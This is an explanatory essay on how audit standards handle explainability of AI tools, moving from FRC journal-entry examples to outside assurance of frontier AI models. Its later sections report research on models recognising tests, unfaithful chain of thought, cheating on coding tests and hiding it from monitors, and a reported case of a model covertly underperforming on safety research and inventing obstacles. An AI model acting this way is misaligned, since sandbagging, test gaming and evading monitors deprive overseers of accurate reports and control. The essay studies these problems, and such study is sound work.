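The FRC illustrates its approach with an imaginary firm that audits a listed retailer. The firm builds a tool to find unusual journal entries, the bookkeeping records that move amounts between accounts. Auditors test these entries because managers can use them to falsify the accounts. Auditors have traditionally filtered the entries by fixed criteria, such as the hour of posting, but the new tool looks for subtler patterns.

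The firm wants its auditors to know which features of an entry made it look unusual, so that they can choose a suitable test. If the tool uses a neural network, identifying those features requires an additional method. The FRC names two, SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) and LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations).

Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). It uses a rule from game theory to divide a model's output among the inputs. Suppose the retailer's bookkeeper posts £9,500 for "store cleaning" at 11 p.m. The tool scores entries from 0 to 100 for unusualness, and it gives this one 80, while the average entry scores 10. For simplicity, suppose only the amount and the hour affect the score. SHAP estimates what the score would be if the tool knew only one of them by filling in the other from the retailer's other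 entries and averaging the results.

| What the tool knows | Average score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10 |
| The amount | 30 |
| The hour | 20 |
| Both | 80 |

The amount adds 20 points if the tool learns it first and 60 if it learns it second. SHAP averages the two, and does the same for the hour:

amount = [(30 − 10) + (80 − 20)] / 2 = 40

hour = [(20 − 10) + (80 − 30)] / 2 = 30

Together they account for the 70-point difference between an average entry and this one. Ten features give 1,024 combinations to consider, so the software usually estimates the answer.

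*"Why Should I Trust You?"* by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME. LIME makes many altered copies of the entry, has the tool score them, and fits a simple formula to the scores, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. In that formula, each £1,000 cut from the amount might lower the score by 7 points, and posting in working hours might lower it by 50. The formula holds only for entries much like this one.

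With either result, the auditor can ask the cleaning company for its invoice and ask the bookkeeper why the entry was made so late at night. But SHAP's 40 points for the amount are easy to misread. The amount alone adds only 20 points, and the hour alone adds 10. Another 40 points arise because a large cleaning bill and a late hour occur together, and SHAP splits these equally between the amount and the hour. An auditor who reads "amount: 40" might look for other large cleaning bills, when the pattern is large bills entered late at night.

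Neither method shows what the network computed between the inputs and the score, or whether somebody cleaned a store. If a bookkeeper invents a £400 bill and posts it at 2 p.m., the entry will probably get a low score, and SHAP will explain that score as clearly as it would a high one.

The explanations can also be wrong about the tool. For *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built models that discriminated by race on real records but not on the artificial records that LIME and SHAP generate. The explanations often failed to show that the models used race. An audit firm has no reason to rig its own tool this way, but the experiment shows that a plausible list of features does not prove how a model treats real entries.

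### What the audit team does next

The FRC's imaginary firm still runs its old rules alongside the network, because the network flags only what is unusual for the company being audited. If staff regularly post sales to the wrong account, those entries look normal. At Equity Funding, where most of the insurance policies were false by the end, such a tool might have flagged the real policies as unusual.

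The firm freezes the network before release so that it stops learning. Its audit software then lets teams use only the latest approved version, which is a familiar general control. The firm also sets a score above which teams must investigate an entry. It relies on judgment as well as experiments with data to set that score, because an entry that fails one rule and that the network rates as slightly unusual may not deserve attention.

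In the example, the tool flags some entries because their amounts are uncommon for their description and time of day. The team checks the amounts and finds them correct. Because the tool's explanation included the description and time, the team realizes that the unflagged entries with the same description may be the unusual ones. It investigates and finds that those entries are genuine transactions recorded with the wrong description.

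A score alone would have given the team little reason to look there. The post hoc explanation did not describe the network's processing, but it was useful because the team compared it with the company's records. However, the FRC wrote the example to illustrate good practice, and a real team under deadline might have stopped checking once the flagged amounts proved correct.

### Language models and agents

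The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (March 2026) covers three ways that generative AI, mainly language models, and agentic AI can harm an audit. The output may be deficient, auditors may misuse a sound output, or the firm may claim more for the tool in its methods than audit standards allow. Deficient output includes invented facts, omissions, distorted meanings, faulty reasoning and inconsistencies.

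Firms can rarely inspect the data used to train a language model, because vendors don't share it. They may also be unable to evaluate a component's internal logic or get assurance about it from anyone else. The FRC says this "does not inherently preclude the use of the component," but may affect the type and amount of testing the firm does. Bank supervisors took a similar position on vendors' models.

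The FRC groups the remedies into design, certification, staff education and human review. A firm can design the tool to split a long task into smaller ones, use a second model to critique the first one's output, or use a calculator for arithmetic. Certification means approving the tool for a particular use after testing it, including on unusual cases, because the tool's opacity makes its failures hard to predict. Staff learn when to use the tool and how to resist automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. For human review, a person checks the tool's output or approves its steps along the way.

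Firms may do more testing and less review, or the reverse. A tool that performs well in testing may need less review, while a tool that lets auditors write their own prompts may need more, because the firm cannot test every prompt in advance. The FRC gives two examples of this trade-off.

| Remedy | Summarizing board minutes | Selecting contracts for testing |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The tool labels each passage so the summary can cite it, summarizes each meeting, then looks for themes across all of them | The tool extracts risky terms from each contract, evaluates them separately and calculates a risk score |
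| Certification | The firm tests minutes from companies of different sizes and industries | The firm tests each prompt, the whole tool, and ambiguous contracts that the tool should refer to a person |
| Staff education | Training warns that the tool sounds confident even when it is wrong | Training covers when to use the tool and which tests each kind of risk calls for |
| Human review | The auditor reads the minutes | The auditor checks that the selection fits what they know of the company, but does not check each contract's classification |

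The auditor still has to read the minutes because the firm doubts that current models can produce consistently good summaries. The firm considered a more complex system that might have made this reading unnecessary, but judged human review a more efficient way to get enough confidence. The tool helps the auditor focus on the relevant passages and may catch something the auditor misses. An omission from the summary does limited harm if the auditor reads the minutes carefully.

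The firm relies on the tool much more for the contracts. Suppose a company has 2,000 contracts, and 40 contain a refund clause that the company ignored when recording revenue. An auditor who tests 60 contracts at random has a 29 percent chance of missing all 40. A tool that reads every contract and overlooks one such clause in ten would find about 36. The FRC accepts that a firm may tolerate a higher risk of errors in a tool's output if the audit as a whole is still less likely to miss a material error.

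The calculation assumes that the tool's errors are unrelated. If the company calls its refunds "goodwill adjustments" and the tool doesn't recognize the phrase, it could miss all 40, just as pricing services that share a source can all be wrong together. The imaginary firm also assumes that the tool will be about as accurate on live audits as it was in testing. This is reasonable only if the test contracts resemble those in live audits, so the firm tests the tool on contracts from different industries and with different wording.

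The FRC also suggests building tools that explain their output, for example by showing the chain of thought, which is the reasoning text a language model writes before its answer. This text may help an auditor understand what an output covers, but it may not match how the model reached that output. Citations to the minutes are better evidence because the auditor can look them up.

### What the largest firms do

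The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) examined how Britain's six largest audit firms approve automated tools. All six had a certification process and tested whether tools worked as intended, by comparing outputs with expected results or reviewing the code. Some had no formal written policy. Only two recorded a tool's limitations in the certification documents, though others put them in training material.

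The audit firms acknowledged that their processes for certifying tools might not address the risks of AI, and were planning changes. The UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) urged them to hurry, because some were already using machine learning to search journal entries and revenue transactions. The firms usually recertified a tool only after somebody noticed that it had changed, though one required recertification at least every three years. They mostly monitored how many teams used a tool, typically for licensing purposes, and none formally measured whether its tools improved audits.

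These findings describe the firms in 2024, when they used generative AI only for aids such as chatbots. The IAASB held eight roundtables with 243 participants in the second half of 2025, and its *Technology Quality Management Roundtables* (2026) reports that firms were expanding their use of AI to detailed transaction testing and to checking that figures agree across the accounts. Some had adopted tiered certification and continuous monitoring, but practice varied widely. Firms may have closed some of the gaps since 2024, but it is hard to know whether the tools are helping without measurements of audit quality.

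### The other standard-setters

The PCAOB amended its standards in June 2024 to cover technology-assisted analysis, the use of software to analyze electronic information. The amendments apply to audits of fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2025. When auditors use criteria to pick items for investigation, they must consider whether those items reveal a misstatement, a weak control or a risk they had missed. An auditor who uses one procedure for two purposes, such as assessing risk and testing a balance, must design it to achieve both. Auditors must also evaluate the reliability of electronic information that the audited company received from outside sources.

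The amendments contain no rule specific to AI and no standard for how well an auditor must be able to explain why a tool picked an item. They fit a filter such as "every entry above $50,000 posted on a weekend" better than a neural network, where the auditor sets a cut-off score but not the features used to compute the scores. PCAOB staff asked firms about generative AI and reported in their *Staff Update on Outreach Activities* (2024) that firms used it mainly for administration and research, and that the firm staff who used it remained responsible for the results.

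The IAASB's draft revision of ISA 500, its standard on audit evidence, would require auditors to evaluate the reliability of information, not just consider it, and to support that evaluation by testing controls or performing other procedures. The draft's attributes of reliability do not include explainability, but the AUASB notes that they are not meant as a checklist.

A companion draft would end the rule that auditors must test every material item in the accounts directly, whatever its assessed risk. That would put more weight on risk assessment, a common use of AI tools. The Public Interest Oversight Board, which oversees the IAASB, wants it to consult regulators further about auditors' over-reliance on technology, according to papers circulated by New Zealand's standard-setter, the NZAuASB (2026).

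Participants in the IAASB's roundtables asked for "sufficient explainability for the tool's intended use." The board responded with guidance that creates no new requirements, because it can write and update guidance faster than rules. It issued the first part of its *Technology Quality Management Guide Series* on November 11, covering basic concepts and firms' responsibilities. The parts on approving, using and monitoring tools are due in 2027.

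The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) comes closest to asking for an explanation. Since December 2024, its code has required accountants who intend to use a technology's output to determine whether that is appropriate for the purpose. They consider, among other factors, whether they or an expert available to them can understand, use and explain the technology, and whether anyone has tested it for that purpose. The code doesn't specify how deep the explanation must go. Cohn (2026) reported in *IESBA reports on ethics for accountants using new tech* that in July IESBA's staff published a further paper on the ethics of emerging technologies.

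Australia's standard-setter, the AUASB, takes a stricter line in *Impact of AI on Auditors* (2025). It advises auditors to understand and review the data and logic a tool uses, and recommends that the tool produce an audit trail of both. It warns that an auditor who cannot explain a tool's logic may be unable to challenge the company's figures. But the advice is not binding, and the AUASB concedes that reviewing the code or repeating the tool's work may be impossible. A firm that followed the advice literally could hardly use a language model, because a log of what the model read and wrote does not record its internal logic.

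### How people respond to advice from AI

In *Man Versus Machine* (2022), Commerford, Dennis and colleagues tested how auditors use an AI's advice. They asked practicing auditors to evaluate a company's complex estimate and gave them evidence that contradicted it. They told some auditors that the evidence came from their firm's AI system, and others that the same evidence came from a human specialist at the firm. The AI group proposed smaller adjustments to the company's figure. The difference was greater when the company had based its estimate on relatively objective inputs.

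Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. It favors management in an audit because the auditor gives less weight to evidence that management is wrong. The experiment predates ChatGPT, so auditors who now use language models every day may react differently.

People can also trust an AI too much. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) describes experiments with 758 management consultants. One task required them to combine a company's spreadsheets with interview notes, and the researchers had chosen a problem that the AI, GPT-4, tended to get wrong. About 84 percent of the consultants working without AI reached the right answer, compared with 60 to 70 percent of those using it. Today's models are far stronger and would make fewer mistakes, but reviewers might also check them less carefully.

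The participants were consultants, not auditors, but their task resembles audit work. The two findings are compatible. Auditors might discount AI advice that contradicts management's figure, because it creates more work and an argument with the client, and too easily accept a finished answer because it saves them work.

Showing people how a model works does not reliably help them notice its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues had people estimate New York apartment prices with a model's help, in experiments with 3,800 participants. Some saw how the model calculated each price, and others saw only the result. People who saw a simple model's workings were better at predicting what it would do. But seeing the workings made people worse at noticing the model's large mistakes, such as its price for an apartment with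 one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspected that the extra information had overloaded them.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) describes five studies in which 731 participants solved mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze alone. This supports the FRC's use of citations, which take an auditor straight to the relevant passage. A SHAP chart helps less, because the auditor still has to find the invoice.

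Evidence from real audits is more limited. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Improving the Audit Process?*, Fedyk, Hodson and colleagues (2022) used employees' résumés to measure how much 36 large audit firms had invested in AI. A one-standard-deviation increase in a firm's investment was associated with a 5 percent lower likelihood that a client later had to restate its accounts. Firms that invest in AI may also be better in other ways, and the data predate the spread of language models.

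### Whether a flag is evidence

Critics argue that auditors learn nothing from an AI tool's flag if they cannot explain it. In a podcast from Britain's Consultative Committee of Accountancy Bodies (CCAB, 2026), a client's finance chief asks why the audit firm's AI rated some transactions as high risk. The audit manager can only reply that the AI identified them as anomalous, and a host objects, "That's just saying the same thing again." In the same story, junior auditors stop looking at anything the AI hasn't flagged, and they document less because everyone assumes the tool has covered it. CalCPA, the California accountants' society, tells members that they cannot treat AI as an "unvetted" black box and must at least know whether a tool performs exact calculations or makes predictions from patterns.

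The usual reply is that a flag only directs further work. The auditor uses the invoice, the contract and the payment to conclude that the £9,500 cleaning bill is genuine, and would need the same evidence if a colleague had picked the entry on a hunch. Responsibility also stays with people. "You can't blame it on the box," the FRC's Mark Babington said, according to Scottish Financial News' *Auditors told they cannot blame AI for failures*.

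This reply works for the items a tool flags but is much weaker for the rest. If the tool flags 50 of the 2,000 contracts and the auditor tests only those, the auditor is partly relying on the tool's rating of the other 1,950 as less risky. No invoice or payment supports that rating unless the auditor gets other evidence about those contracts. The critics' point about junior auditors is therefore stronger than their point about the unexplained flag. A firm could test a random sample of unflagged contracts to see what the tool missed, which would reveal more than a longer explanation of why it flagged the 50. In the FRC's example, auditors stay alert for signs of risk in the unflagged contracts, but the firm relies mainly on its earlier tests of the tool.

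For AI tools used in audits, the FRC expects level 3 on the explanation scale where the auditor needs to know why a tool picked an item, and as much of level 2 as the vendor will disclose. It does not insist on level 4 for bought components, and its definition of explainability excludes level 5. Firms rely instead on tests before release, citations auditors can check, and ordinary audit work on the items a tool selects. For items the tool does not select, they rely mostly on the pre-release tests.

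## Outside assurance of frontier AI systems

An audit firm can test a language model on old contracts before its staff use it, but it cannot see how the developer trained the model or what went wrong during training. In 2026 some developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, began to let outsiders see part of this. These outsiders are mostly small research groups such as METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They want to know whether a model might deceive people, sabotage its work or evade its developer's controls, and whether the reasons it gives for an answer are the real ones. They can test the model's behavior, read its chain of thought, use tools to examine its internal activity, and inspect the developer.

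### Behavioral tests

In a behavioral test, evaluators give a model a task and record what it does. They might let it run a small company's email, tell it that a lie would save a sale, and see whether it lies. The test requires no explanation of how the model works. Auditors tested payroll programs in a similar way, by feeding them made-up transactions. Both methods cover only the situations the tester thought of.

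Unlike a payroll program, a language model may behave differently if it recognizes that it is being tested. For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were tests. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. The same year, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model remarked on being tested in about 13 percent of the transcripts from an automated audit. That figure is a minimum, because a model can recognize a test without remarking on it. Today's models are much more capable than the ones in these studies.

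A model can behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the model often wrote that it was probably in a test, and the researchers showed that this awareness itself reduced covert actions, so some of the improvement might disappear in real use.

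Suppose a model breaks a rule in 2 percent of ordinary tasks but never when it recognizes a test. If it recognized no tests, a run of 500 would almost certainly reveal a violation. If it recognizes 90 percent of them, there is a 37 percent chance that all 500 will show no violation. A bank's trading losses give better evidence about its risk model, because the losses are the same size whether or not a supervisor counts them.

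Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons not to rely on testing a finished model: the model may recognize that it is being tested, it can do harm inside the company long before its release, and much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model.

### What the chain of thought reveals

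A model's chain of thought can read like an actuary's memo yet omit the real reason for an answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues tested for this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by giving models multiple-choice questions, then repeating them with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favored answer A. In cases where a model switched to the hinted answer, evidently because of the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 percent.

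In one case, researchers could see how a model's written reasoning differed from its computation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic asked a small model to multiply the cosine of a large number by five and round down, and told it that they had got 4. The model could not work out the cosine, but wrote that it was 0.8, which gives 4. The researchers traced its internal activity and found that it had worked backward from their answer. A valuer who picks the discount rate that produces the client's price does much the same. Recalculating the figures would not reveal the problem in either case.

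Chain of thought is more useful for catching misconduct. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks, for example by making the tests pass without solving the problem. A second model that read its chain of thought caught 95 percent of the cheating, while one that saw only its actions caught 60 percent. But when the researchers penalized the model for writing about cheating, it learned to cheat without writing about it. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) later found that this kind of monitoring works fairly well, though not perfectly, on most frontier models, and works better when they reason at greater length.

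These findings are compatible. A model can use a hint without writing anything down, but it is hard to carry out a plan with many steps without writing some of them out. So an evaluator has some reason to expect that an elaborate deception would leave signs in the text, but much less reason to believe that the text gives the true basis for a particular answer. Even whether a deception would leave signs depends on how the developer trained the model, which an outsider cannot learn from the text.

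### A difference that monitors missed

On November 4, 2026, OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. Its staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during safety research. OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks. Astra completed about 10 percent of the graded items when the instructions framed the work as safety research, and about 16 percent when they framed it as research to make models more capable. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had essentially no gap.

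OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this. One difficulty is that the model failed 84 percent of items under one framing and 90 percent under the other, so a single failure is almost no evidence that the framing had an effect. The comparison worked because OpenAI changed one input and held the rest constant, which is level 3 on the five-level scale. If the items were independent, an evaluator would need about 500 under each framing to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that six-point difference at the usual statistical threshold.

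OpenAI found that the gap grew during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, and that it was associated with ethical doubts the model expressed about the work, but did not find the exact cause. OpenAI thought an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. An auditor would still object to the concealment, because a specialist who accepts an assignment and quietly does poor work does more damage than one who declines it.

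Staff suspicion prompted the comparison. An outside evaluator without access to those staff could have run thousands of other tests and never tried this one.

### Reading internal activity

Interpretability tools might eventually show what a model is doing without relying on what it writes. The 2025 study that traced the cosine problem provided satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts tried, and even those traces left out part of the computation. On December 3, 2026, Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team was moving away from trying to fully explain neural networks and would concentrate on safety work that can produce results within 18 months.

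Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but that translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already uses such tools in monitors that run on its products, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. This assessment is more credible because the team has good reason to be optimistic about the field, and it means that level 5 is not close for frontier models.

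A partial reading of a model's internals can still help an auditor if the auditor can tell whether it is relevant. Yoo (2026), in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, tested this with a small language model as the auditor. The auditor read 60 passages from AI laws and policies and reported what each one required. In some versions it also received readings from inside a second model that had processed the same passage, such as labels for the patterns that were active. In a control version, Yoo supplied readings from a different passage, with nothing to indicate the mismatch.

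The AI auditor cited about ten pieces of evidence per report when the readings matched the passage, and almost as many when they did not. Human reviewers rated 39 of the 60 control reports as largely correct about the passage but also as seriously misusing the evidence. Only three of those 39 reports included a warning that the evidence was weak.

The reports could be correct because the passage itself contained the answer, and the irrelevant readings added nothing to it. Even matching readings made the reports worse on average. Reviewers rated those reports' grounding in the passage at 3.25 out of 5, compared with 4.52 for reports that used only excerpts and notes from the passage. Combining excerpts and readings produced the most useful reports, although misuse of evidence remained higher than with excerpts alone. Yoo used models far smaller than today's best, and a stronger auditor might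 notice the mismatch. The experiment didn't test human auditors, but human auditors who checked fair values piece by piece made a similar mistake.

### Assurance levels for AI companies

Several recent proposals borrow directly from financial auditing. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) based their report template on accounting practice and tried the approach on a document-tagging tool and a housing program, but not on a frontier model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed scheme for frontier developers, with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an audit can support.

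| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months. Queries to several versions of one system, its chain of thought, a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, glaring gaps in safeguards | Differences between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least months. Some access to model internals, samples of training logs, incident records, staff interviews | Careless safety work, selective reporting of good test results | Problems outside the samples, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
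| AAL-3, high | Several years. Full access to models and training data, authority to examine anything | Most concealment, major hidden training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring equipment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous. Tamper-evident logs, hardware inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

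The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Its cost estimates, which are very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit and $1 million or more for AAL-2. In January it described AAL-3 as very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible, but said both might become possible in 2027 with heavy investment.

These levels demand less than an accountant would expect from their names. Reasonable assurance in a financial audit covers fraud as well as error, but at AAL-2 the auditor assumes that the company is not actively deceiving them. An audit that could have caught Infinity Q's founder forging term sheets would be closer to AAL-3.

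Confidence rises from one AAL to the next mainly because auditors see more and rely less on the company's word. AAL-3 calls for extensive interpretability research, but no level requires anyone to explain a model's internal mechanism. Brundage and colleagues instead want auditors to reproduce some of the company's tests, confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use, and read the records of decisions to release it. They also want auditors to count it against a company if it refuses access without a good reason.

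An audit opinion on a frontier model also goes out of date quickly. Financial accounts describe a fixed date, but a developer can change a model the week after an audit. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) estimates that assurance about a model's behavior goes out of date fastest, because models and ways of attacking them keep changing. Assurance about a company's governance lasts longer but is weaker evidence of what the model will do. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that an audit conclusion lapse automatically when its assumptions stop being true. The scheme lacks an equivalent of materiality, because nobody has yet agreed on how large a change should make a conclusion lapse.

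The authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and other groups that evaluate AI companies and would gain work if the proposal succeeded. They also propose strict rules for themselves, under which lead auditors would hold no shares in the company they audit and, at AAL-3, someone other than that company would have to fund the audit.

AEF-1, a voluntary standard that the AI Evaluator Forum published in 2025, gives evaluators a checklist for showing that they had a basic degree of independence, access and transparency. Their payment must not depend on the results, and they must disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer. The standard covers access to the AI system, data and documentation. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), the standard doesn't require access to the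 development process, the underlying code or the people who built the system.

### Whether the developer's staff understand their work

In the older cases, auditors could usually assume that somebody understood the system. A geologist could defend the 90 percent figure, and a programmer could explain the overtime rule. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI now writes at least three quarters of their new code, so the engineers responsible for a training program may never have read it.

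Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs of this in open-source AI projects. Between early 2024 and the spring of 2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose 183 percent. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell by more than half, even on code with no detectable AI involvement. The drop in comments may partly reflect better code, and open-source projects may not resemble frontier labs. Still, reviewers are dealing with much more material.

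Proposed comprehension audits would test whether the people responsible still understand what they approve. Suppose a team directs several hundred AI agents to change how a lab trains its next model. An auditor studies the change, then calls the team to a meeting at short notice so nobody has time to cram. The team answers questions for up to about 90 minutes without help from AI. Each important point needs an explanation from at least one member.

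The team needs to understand deeply the design, the software's behavior and the process it followed, and to know the results well. It does not have to explain the model's internals or the root causes of the model's behavior beyond what the industry generally understands. The team can pass, pass on condition that it fixes a gap, or fail. If it fails, the lab must pause every release that depends on the work until the team fixes the problem.

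Auditors would examine only a sample. If a fraction f of all projects would fail, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)^n

With a failure rate of 25 percent, 17 audits have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure. With a rate of 5 percent, the chance drops to 58 percent, and reaching 99 percent takes 90 audits. The paper suggests using warning signs, such as a drop in human review, to choose some of the projects to audit.

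No frontier lab has tried the scheme, and its authors acknowledge that the grading criteria are immature. Auditors who depend on a lab for money or access may also hesitate to stop a release. Excusing staff from explaining the model's internals is still sensible, because a test that everyone fails cannot distinguish careful teams from careless ones. But the exemption limits what a pass can prove. OpenAI's engineers might have passed a comprehension audit on GPT-6 Astra without knowing why it did worse on safety research.

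### Evaluators inside the companies

In 2024, Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors who could only send a model questions and read its answers would miss too much. They wanted auditors to have access to models' weights and internal activity, and to documents, code and data from development. Developers have since given evaluators access to documents and staff more readily than to their models' internals.

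In 2025, METR reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk that its models would sabotage the company's work. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, an internal critique, written answers and interviews with key employees. METR (2026) did a similar review for Claude Opus 4.6. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' unedited chains of thought.

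In another review, published on October 20, METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend, was low as of July 15. But METR attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training, and it doubted that Anthropic's methods would reliably have detected a high risk. With access to the unredacted assessment, METR also saw examples of past misbehavior that led it to rate some sabotage risks as higher, and the monitoring as weaker, than the public version suggested. Anthropic had the right to block the review or redact any part of it but did neither, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026).

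By then Anthropic had announced better terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026), which gave a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic argued that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, so outsiders should see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the projects.

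| Arrangement | People and time | What they examine | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, ongoing | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged material and, usually, model architecture | No veto. Anthropic can require redactions in set categories |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Whether models subvert controls in training, tests or internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it | Independent, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. Apollo can describe the limits on its work |
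| Transluce at OpenAI | On site for six weeks | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception and similar behavior | Independent, with the same rights for OpenAI |

METR's position at Anthropic is the strongest of these and comes closest to AAL-2. 春夏冬 reports that Anthropic withholds the architecture from METR because METR also works with other developers and might leak it by accident, and because the architecture seldom matters to a risk assessment. Anthropic staff can approve exceptions. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access, and those on its lowest tier need its approval to publish.

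The redactions are a serious limit. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reports that Anthropic decides what falls within the categories it can redact. However, METR can comment publicly on the access it received and whether a redaction was justified.

The effect was visible within weeks, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR assessed how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, not whether the models were safe. Its staff spent over eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that progress on well-specified tasks had become roughly twice as fast, but would not have been surprised by a speedup as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. Anthropic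 redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions, and list in general terms what was missing.

Readers of a company's accounts don't see the auditor's evidence, but in the United States the PCAOB can inspect the audit file and penalize a firm whose opinion lacks support. No comparable body can check whether METR's hidden evidence supports its conclusion, so readers have to rely on METR's reputation and its freedom to complain.

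OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment to employee-level access, but OpenAI's pilot appears much more restrictive, according to MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but agreed that OpenAI had not kept the promise. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's project. As a result, Apollo might be unable to determine whether the models can act against users, though it can at least tell the public why. An auditor of accounts in that position would have to consider declining to give an opinion.

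Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom supervisors station inside large banks. The comparison makes the arrangement look stronger than it is, because a bank cannot send its examiners away. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges argues that an accountant with ties that close would probably have to step aside. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute for testing.

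Funding evaluators is a further difficulty. According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment from Anthropic for the October assessment, though it used free access to Anthropic's models. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it but says pooled or government funding would be better. Companies pay their financial auditors too, but those auditors answer to a regulator and usually have many other clients. Only a few companies build frontier models, so an evaluator that loses one as a client may lose much of its work. Anthropic plans to propose by December 15 how governments could fund evaluators and guarantee their access and independence.

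Outside evaluators of frontier models can reach level 3 on the explanation scale through tests, and METR's team at Anthropic can reach much of level 2 for how the company trains and monitors its models. Outside evaluators do not normally get level 4, although the developer could supply it, and nobody has level 5. They rely instead on matched comparisons, chains of thought, partial readings of internal activity, and the interviews and records that the developer agrees to share.

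## Arguments for and against applying the accounting bar to AI reasoning

Audit rules have never required an actuary, an appraiser or a pricing service to fully explain an internal mechanism, and some philosophers conclude that requiring AI to do so would be unfair. Critics can answer that auditors accepted partial explanations because other safeguards made up for the gaps, and that AI may lack those safeguards.

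### The double-standard argument

An auditor who asks an actuary why a loss reserve went up will hear reasons, such as rising medical bills, but will not learn what went on in the actuary's brain. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argued that demanding more than such reasons from an algorithm sets a double standard.

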